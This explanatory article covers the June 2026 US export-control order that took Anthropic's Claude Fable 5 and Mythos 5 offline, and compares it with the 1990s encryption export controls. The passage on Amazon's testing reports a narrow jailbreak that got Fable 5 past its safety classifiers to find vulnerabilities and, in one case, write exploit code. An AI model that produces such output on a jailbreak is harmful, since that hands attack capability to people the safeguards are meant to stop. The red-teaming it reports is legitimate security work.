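# Emergency government orders to shut down AI models in use, and the lessons of the 1990s encryption export controls

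## What does it mean for a government to switch off an AI model?

An emergency shutdown order is a government measure that forces a company to withdraw an AI model that people are already using. In the best-known case, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a letter on June 12, 2026 that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its two newest and most powerful models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. General access returned on July 1. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the result as a "global kill switch" (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

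Lutnick relied on export control, the law that governs which goods, software and information may go to foreign places or people. The closest American precedent is the government's use of export controls against encryption software in the 1990s. Lawyers and officials now disagree about whether the executive may use this law to shut down a model, what it owes the company when it does, whether a court can check it, and whether a shutdown makes anyone safer. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know how a model reaches its users and how export licensing works.

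### Weights, hosting and safeguards

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that can be stored on a disk. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the model's architecture, which specifies the calculations that use them, together make up the entire working model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so what a government can do about a model depends mostly on who has the weights.

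Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, so their weights stay on servers under Anthropic's control. A user types a prompt into a website or an app, or a customer's software sends it through an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program calls another). The servers run the calculation and return the answer, but the user never receives the weights, the architecture or the source code. Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can alter the model overnight, put a filter in front of it, or cut off access within minutes. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic had pulled both models within hours.

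The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead, and people download, copy, modify and run them on their own hardware, often in other countries. A government can order the developer to take down its download page and publish no more versions, but to stop people using existing copies, officials would have to find every holder and every mirror. In practice, then, a government can shut down only hosted models, and even then it has to get the company to act. The legal means of doing so differ a good deal.

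The dispute in June was about safeguards. A safety classifier is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs and flags those in categories the developer wants to block. In Fable 5, classifiers diverted requests touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to the law professor Oren Perez in *The Law of Stop* (2026). Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Much of the difference between the public and restricted products was therefore in the screening around the weights.

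A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior, while a universal one unlocks a whole class, such as most of a model's hacking abilities. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It described the technique that worried the government as a narrow one, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic also suspected that no provider could yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. Its approach was to keep narrow jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones hard to find, and keep customer data for 30 days to watch for attacks.

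This is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the administration considered the same jailbreak much more serious. But if Anthropic is right that every current safeguard has some weakness, finding a jailbreak is not enough to determine which models should be shut down, and someone has to decide how serious the weakness must be to justify a shutdown.

### How US export control works

The main statute for items with both civilian and military uses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements it through detailed rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An exporter first determines whether its product is "subject to the EAR", a category that includes foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content. It then consults the Commerce Control List, which assigns a number to each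 type of controlled item and sets license requirements according to the reason for control and the destination (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). An otherwise uncontrolled product may still need a license because of its buyer or intended use, for example if it is going to a foreign army.

An exporter that needs a license applies to BIS, which reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments. They consider some applications case by case and review others under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as close to a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service.

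Before June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were under no such restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list. The Trump administration abandoned it that May.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines "export" more broadly than ordinary speech does. The definition covers sending an item out of the country in any manner, and also releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a laboratory in Boston shows controlled chip designs to a visiting engineer from China, it has exported them to China. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents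 and certain protected persons, such as refugees. Universities, research institutes and technology companies are typical applicants for deemed export licenses, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports*.

The definition leaves out object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people can hardly read. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange. The main statutory dispute about the June 12 order is whether somebody who gets an answer from a hosted model has received any "technology".

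The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually publishes new export controls as rules, but it can also write privately to a single company to say that certain transactions now need a license. Exporters call this an "is-informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. According to BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), each letter specifies which items or activities need a license, what policy BIS will apply to applications, and how to apply. A company that ignores a letter faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as for any other breach of a license requirement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, S&P Global (2026) reported.

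The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) needs a ground for each letter, and Lutnick cited two. One is *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, which lets BIS require a license where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up serving military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran, North Korea or a few other countries. License applications under this section face a presumption of denial. The other is a provision of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

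Until 2026, the best-known letters concerned computer chips. On August 31, 2022, Nvidia disclosed that the government had barred it from selling its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to Chinese customers without permission, and that up to $400 million in sales was at risk, as Fortune (2022) reported. AMD, its main American rival, received a similar notice. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) described such letters as rare at the time. By June 2026, BIS was using them "fairly regularly" for chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

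The 2022 letters let BIS act faster than it could have by rulemaking, but they bound only the companies that received them. Computer manufacturers that built machines around the same chips received none, as one of them or their advisers pointed out in a written question to BIS. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge, would not say whether the letters existed, but could say that a published rule of October 7 now governed (Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). That rule wrote the letters' requirements into the regulations, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022), and opened them to public comment. It came little more than five weeks after Nvidia's disclosure.

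Later notices were costlier, and BIS did not always follow them with a rule. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip designed to fall within the earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter (NVIDIA, 2025). In August, BIS approved sales of the chip in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. BIS also told makers of chip-design software that year that they needed licenses for China, then dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes both reversals. Officials can impose a license requirement in a day, and they can also trade it away for reasons that have little to do with the danger of the product.

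Even so, the chip controls concerned particular products going to particular countries. Nvidia could go on selling to everyone else.

### Four things people call a shutdown

News reports and lawmakers use "shutdown", "kill switch" and "recall" almost interchangeably. The words cover at least four legal situations.

In the simplest case, an official uses a statutory power to order an operator to stop, and the operator must comply, as when an aviation authority grounds a type of aircraft. Perez looked for such powers in forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be built with a "stop" button or something similar so that people can interrupt them, but it does not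 specify who may press it. In the United States, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but Congress had enacted no federal power to order a shutdown when Perez wrote that October.

A license requirement instead forbids a transaction unless the government has given permission. The company may apply for permission and continue everything the requirement does not cover. The requirement does not formally oblige the company to shut anything down, but it has that effect when the company cannot separate the forbidden transactions from the permitted ones and permission is unlikely or slow.

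Officials can also ask a company to delay or withdraw a model without ordering it to. In late June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Perez reports that OpenAI complied under protest and that the request rested on voluntary agreements. That request delayed a launch, but officials have apparently asked for a withdrawal too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw in Fable 5 or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused.

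A request creates no legal duty, so a company that agrees to it has little to challenge in court. How free the company is to refuse depends on what it expects to happen if it does. Kessler told the House committee that, after the June 12 order, companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. BIS already gives some weight to cooperation in its ordinary work. When it asks a company to look out for a suspicious buyer, it counts a helpful answer in the company's favor in any later enforcement case, even an unrelated one.

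The last possibility is a recall under a safety statute, as with cars and household goods. The legislature sets a standard, an agency finds that a product fails it, and the manufacturer must repair or withdraw the product for all its customers, whatever their nationality. Anthropic used the word in its statement, objecting to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but no American statute provides for the recall of an AI model.

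The June 12 order took the form of a license requirement. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote, "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Six days later, members of Congress also called the order a license requirement in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

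The order was in effect a direct command to stop, because it applied immediately to every foreign national in the world, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The complaint behind the order, a fault in a product's safeguards, was the kind of problem that recall statutes cover.

Because the government used a license requirement, Lutnick could loosen it customer by customer. On June 26 he let recipients on an attached list have Mythos 5 without a license, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Using a license requirement also means that the legal argument is about what counts as an export, although officials were worried about whether the model was safe.

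### What any emergency power has to settle

Perez argues that talk of a kill switch makes an institutional problem look like an engineering one. A working switch does not settle who may use it, what evidence justifies using it, or whose knowledge counts in the decision. Any emergency power raises those questions, as well as questions about how far the measure reaches, how long it lasts and who reviews it.

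The June 12 order settled each of these questions, though often only by default. The Commerce Secretary made the decision without a formal interagency review. On the evidence, Anthropic says the letter contained no specifics, while Kessler says the government made its own assessment of the risk and did not act on a phone call. The order covered foreign nationals of every country, although the regulation it cited concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. The order was to last "until further notice", with no expiry date and no stated condition for lifting it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on June 23 to strike down the order. The government lifted the controls a week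 later.

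## What happened when the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Lutnick sent Anthropic three letters about the two models in June 2026. The first, on June 12, imposed the controls. The second, on June 26, relaxed them for some users of Mythos 5, and the third, on June 30, withdrew them. Reporters saw all three letters, so their main contents are well documented. The phone calls before the first letter are harder to reconstruct, because most of the people who described them spoke anonymously and for one side.

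### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case.

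It is uncertain whether the government approved the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected. Anthropic did not legally need approval, but whether it had approval is relevant to officials' later complaint that it had been reckless.

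Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and officials had become uneasy about Project Glasswing, which since April had given selected organizations access to Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawing partly on Washington Post reporting. The administration approved a list of 111 organizations for access, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

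The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. That story relied on anonymous sources, and the newspaper belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, as Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* pointed out. His ownership matters because Amazon set off that week's events.

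Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 when they found a way to prompt it past its safeguards. The model then identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of other companies' models were also a concern. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

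Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* that a White House official said the administration ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". Like the Post's story, this account relies on unnamed people for the NSA's view.

On Friday, June 12, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. One of them told Axios the conversations began early and lasted for hours. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. Eastern call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. By that account, the deadline passed at 2:30, nearly three hours before the letter arrived. Some later summaries, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), attribute the 90-minute deadline to the letter, but the letter took effect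 immediately.

At Trump's direction, Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn him that a letter was coming, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Amodei realized that the models would have to go offline and called back that night, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access. Only one unnamed official has described that exchange. If the description is accurate, Lutnick intended to shut the models down for everyone, although the letter restricted only foreign access.

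### What the June 12 letter contained

Reuters described a copy of the letter on June 15, and Bloomberg News printed its main sentence on June 16, though some later papers call the letter unpublished. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* confirms the June 16 date. According to the text reproduced by News Times, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement also covered deemed exports. Lutnick threatened penalties and explained how to apply for a license.

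The two news agencies differ about whether Lutnick gave a reason, but their accounts are compatible. Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. A Reuters story, which the Miami Herald ran as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reported a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Lutnick named the risk that the regulation covers but apparently offered no facts to show that either model posed it. Neither agency reported any mention of Amazon's finding or of a fix that would satisfy the department.

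Congress was no better informed. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding and the technical evaluations behind it. In the letter, which Representative Liccardo's office released, they also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first and what criteria the department would use to lift the requirement.

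### The two accounts

Sacks gave the most detailed defense of the order by a named person. He posted on X the next day that the government had acted reluctantly and that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the order, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He called the jailbreak grave because it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", a phrase quoted by Lawfare. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The remaining details came from anonymous sources on both sides.

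| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic responded on Friday | An unnamed official told Fox Business that the company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. | A source close to the company told Fox Business that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch within 15 minutes. |
| What the government asked for | Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Amodei refused. | The same source said that the government asked only for a withdrawal within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. |
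| What evidence the government offered | Unnamed officials said they had Amazon's findings and had consulted the NSA. | Anthropic said on the record that the government had given it only verbal evidence. |
| How serious the flaw was | Officials said it opened up the dangerous cyber abilities of Mythos. | Anthropic said on the record that the jailbreak was narrow and the results minor. |

The accounts of the request may differ less than they seem to. Officials told Cai and Haslett that Amodei asked for more time and information without committing to pull the model, and that Bessent told him this was a "bad decision". Amodei evidently declined to withdraw Fable 5 immediately, but the officials' account is much weaker evidence that he refused to fix it. Officials still thought the company was too dismissive. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never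 have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the model or pause access.

Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence covers only what the government had supplied. Amazon had already notified Anthropic, which by Friday night had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic therefore knew roughly what the objection was, but it did not have the government's own analysis of why the finding threatened national security.

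The seriousness of the jailbreak remains in dispute. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said only that the technique had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5*, added that the model had produced exploit code in one case. Anthropic still considered the finding minor because its classifiers have a safety margin: they block many requests that are probably harmless as well as dangerous ones. A prompt that gets past the classifiers may therefore reach only harmless material, and Anthropic said this was true of Amazon's technique. It also said that weaker models could reproduce the results.

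Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and reached a similar view. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, since the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that people defending software normally ask.

Kessler's July testimony is the clearest on-record statement that the government did its own analysis. He would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy's call, according to S&P Global, and said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. He did not say when CAISI had examined Amazon's technique. Lutnick's letter came only about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent, so any government testing of the technique before the order must have been quick.

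Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* offers a competing explanation for the order, connecting it to fears that an organization had given China access to Mythos, though it was unclear which organization or how. This would explain why Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, and why he included Mythos 5, which the public could not use. But an administration official told Axios that the government wanted to restrict models as capable as Mythos until it was sure its own security systems could withstand them. Officials may well have had several motives.

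Trump's comments do not settle the matter. On June 19 he said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). He seems to have been describing how the company behaved after the order rather than rebutting his officials.

### What customers lost

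Customers lost Anthropic's two best models but kept access to the rest. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, but some companies had already built it into internal tools, sales platforms and systems for managing code. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find all software that called either model and disable or reroute it. Companies whose users were all American had to do this too.

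Many contracts also did not provide for the interruption. Suppliers usually give credits for short technical outages, and customers can often end a contract after a very long one, but Spencer Fane observed that a suspension of two or three weeks by government order fits neither case. Customers had no notice of the order and no part in the talks that followed, and one of them sued.

Security teams objected most loudly. On Sunday, June 14, cybersecurity executives and experts sent an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the restrictions. Reuters counted more than 80 signers and Bloomberg more than a hundred, from companies including Nvidia, Adobe, Zoom and Google. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes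 Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The signers knew the subject, but some had a stake in the outcome. Google and Nvidia both had access to Mythos through Glasswing, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

The order showed foreign governments and companies how much they depended on decisions in Washington. Some European lawmakers called America's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

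### The talks and the June 26 exemption

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday and met CAISI's researchers at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Anthropic repeated that the concerns were overblown. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), officials still believed that users could get around some of Fable 5's guardrails and reach the stronger abilities of Mythos, and the talks ended that day with the controls in place. Herrera and Nolan wrote that press accounts at the time reported that officials were demanding guardrails nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say no known technique can provide such guardrails.

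The rest of the negotiation was private. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove that it had already fixed the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, Anthropic made more, and the agency heads gradually approved them. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, had a leading role in the talks and went through the models' behavior line by line with government specialists. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei's hands-off role had reduced friction, but a source told Axios that Amodei had never stepped aside.

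On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Brown that there had been "significant progress" and that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5. The letter's Annex A listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Earlier in the month, about 200 firms had had access to Mythos through Glasswing.

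In the letter, which Axios reported, Lutnick kept the power to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. He also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what that meant. He did not mention Fable 5, which stayed under the original controls. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government could choose who received it.

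### The terms of release

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, which implies that the risks had fallen since June 12. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1. Mythos 5 remained restricted, and the company kept discussing with the government which other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could have it.

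Sources count the days differently because the controls ended a day before the outage did. The controls lasted 18 days, from June 12 to June 30, and the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) gives that figure. Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for 19 days, until July 1. Axios wrote of a "20-day showdown", apparently counting both the first and last days. The ban on Mythos 5 lasted 14 days for the organizations in Annex A.

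The June 30 letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. In the letter's final paragraph, as quoted by Spencer Fane, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

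The main technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives 99.9%, which is not the company's figure.) As before, blocked requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which may make Fable 5 less useful to the security teams who had asked for it back.

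Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account seems to conflict with the official's, in which CAISI rejected the first repairs, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong by industry standards but insufficient for a model this capable.

Anthropic described its wider promises in more detail than Lutnick did. It promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the testing. It also promised to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. The company had already been doing some of this work with the government for nearly two years.

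It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A technique that only reproduced what weaker models can do would score low on the first measure. Officials and Anthropic had no such agreed scale on June 12.

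Lutnick's letter did not define a breach of the commitments or promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal before new controls, according to Spencer Fane. Whether Anthropic is complying therefore depends heavily on the department's judgment. In September Lutnick told Axios that he trusted the company: "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

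## How did the United States control encryption in the 1990s, and what came of it?

In the 1990s, the US government used export licenses to influence how American companies built encryption software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of binary digits, can read it. The dispute over who could sell encryption, and how strong it could be, lasted most of the decade and became known as the Crypto Wars. By January 2000 the government had given up most of the controls.

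### Why encryption was on the munitions list

For much of the twentieth century, almost the only users of advanced encryption were armies, diplomats and intelligence agencies, and the government listed it as a munition alongside weapons. In 1976 two researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, described public-key cryptography. Each user has two linked keys: a public one, with which anyone can scramble a message, and a private one that unscrambles it. Strangers could now communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret. Commercial demand took off in the 1980s, when companies began to keep confidential data on networked computers, according to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*

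This worried the NSA, which depends on reading what it intercepts. The fullest account of the controls from the time is *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress had ordered. After talking to senior officials, the council's committee concluded that the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, because intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less and wanted to put that off. The other was to watch and influence the industry. A company that wanted to export an encryption product had to show it to the government first, so officials learned how it worked and could press for changes.

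The State Department's munitions list gave officials more freedom than the Commerce Control List. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide on a license, had to consider whether buyers could get an equivalent product abroad, and might have to defend its decision in court. The State Department had no deadline and could ignore foreign competition, and courts could not review its licensing decisions.

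A company seeking an export license usually began by discussing its design with the NSA. It then applied to the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls, which took the NSA's advice on how sensitive the product was and who would use it. The NSA pointed out that formal applications took only a few weeks, but companies also counted the time spent in talks beforehand. When one firm wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, officials told it that approval would be a rubber stamp, but it was still waiting more than a year later. When the department refused a license, its reasons could be classified, and the company had no independent body to appeal to.

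Companies could avoid most of this if the State Department agreed that a product belonged on the Commerce list. In 1992 officials and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, settled on a quick route for mass-market software. A product qualified if it used one of two named algorithms, RC2 or RC4, with a 40-bit key. To check, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, then compared the encrypted result with the correct one. It published the detailed conditions in a department newsletter and could change them without public comment. Software for banking transactions could use encryption of any strength, because officials wanted to protect the world's financial system.

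### How much protection a longer key gives

A key of *n* bits is a string of *n* ones and zeros, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. An attacker who knows no shortcut can try them one by one (a brute-force search) and will on average find the right one about halfway through. Each added bit doubles the search time. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so searching for it takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long.

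In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested about 830,000 keys a second. The calculation below applies that speed to longer keys.

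| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | about 2,750 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | about 700,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁵ years |

The committee looked for a technical reason for the 40-bit limit and found none. It thought the number was most likely a political compromise. Many people outside government assumed that officials had chosen a key length short enough for the NSA to break the encryption.

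The 56-bit length came from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's standard for unclassified data. IBM had developed a cipher with a 128-bit key and reportedly shortened it to 56 bits after talks with the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. A 56-bit key was less safe than the figure of 2,750 years suggested, because an attacker could buy or build something much faster than one graphics computer. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later, the government announced that companies could export 56-bit products to most of the world.

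### PGP and the Clipper chip

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, finished an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. He worked faster because Senator Joe Biden had added language to a draft anti-terrorism bill saying that the government should be able to obtain the plain text of messages. PGP was free, and its keys were far longer than the export limit. The Independent reported that a friend of Zimmermann's put it on the internet. Copies soon spread around the world.

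In 1993 the US Customs Service opened a formal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a license. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote in a letter reproduced in *Dubois' correspondence* that the offense carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The program had first gone onto computers in the United States, so if a foreigner then downloaded it, it was unclear who had exported it. The National Research Council's committee could find no formal document that answered the question.

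The investigation started two months before the White House announced its plan for encryption. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, think officials may have encouraged the investigation to remove an obstacle to the plan, but they offer only the timing as evidence. In January 1996 the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Jose announced that it would not prosecute anyone over PGP, and declined to give reasons. A prosecutor stressed that the law had not changed, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. Zimmermann had spent three years at risk of prison, and other programmers still did not know whether they were allowed to post encryption software online. John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation had argued in 1994 that such vagueness suited the government, because people who had the right to export were afraid to do so.

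On April 16, 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which government engineers had designed to encrypt telephone calls with an algorithm stronger than most commercial ones. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow, so that police with legal authority could still listen to calls. To make abuse harder, it would split each key between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department. Use of the chip was voluntary, but officials planned to buy so many Clipper devices that private buyers would adopt them too.

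The idea was unpopular outside government. The institute received 320 public comments, and only two were favorable. In a CNN/Time poll of March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. Critics did not trust the government with the keys, and companies doubted that foreigners would buy telephones that American officials could tap. In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could block the government's access while still using the encryption.

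Blaze's discovery embarrassed Clipper's designers, and Kehl and colleagues call it the "final death blow" for Clipper. The administration still pursued key escrow until about 1997, proposing software versions in which private companies would hold the spare keys.

### The move to the Commerce Department

From 1995 the administration offered looser export controls to companies that would adopt key escrow. In August of that year, it made its first offer, proposing to move software with keys of up to 64 bits to the Commerce list if the keys were "properly escrowed". Few companies were interested.

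The National Research Council published its findings the next year. Its committee recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. It wanted the government to relax export controls gradually and allow exports of DES, but not abolish the controls. It also concluded that people could debate encryption policy sensibly without classified information, though officials had often suggested otherwise. In June 2026, officials similarly cited an NSA assessment of Fable 5 that they did not publish.

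On October 1, 1996, Vice President Al Gore announced that commercial encryption would no longer count as a munition, and on November 15 President Clinton signed the order that moved control of its export to the Commerce Department. Companies had wanted this for years because Commerce's rules were friendlier, but the order withheld some of the advantages. Officials still did not have to consider whether foreign companies sold the same products, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, gained a vote on export policy.

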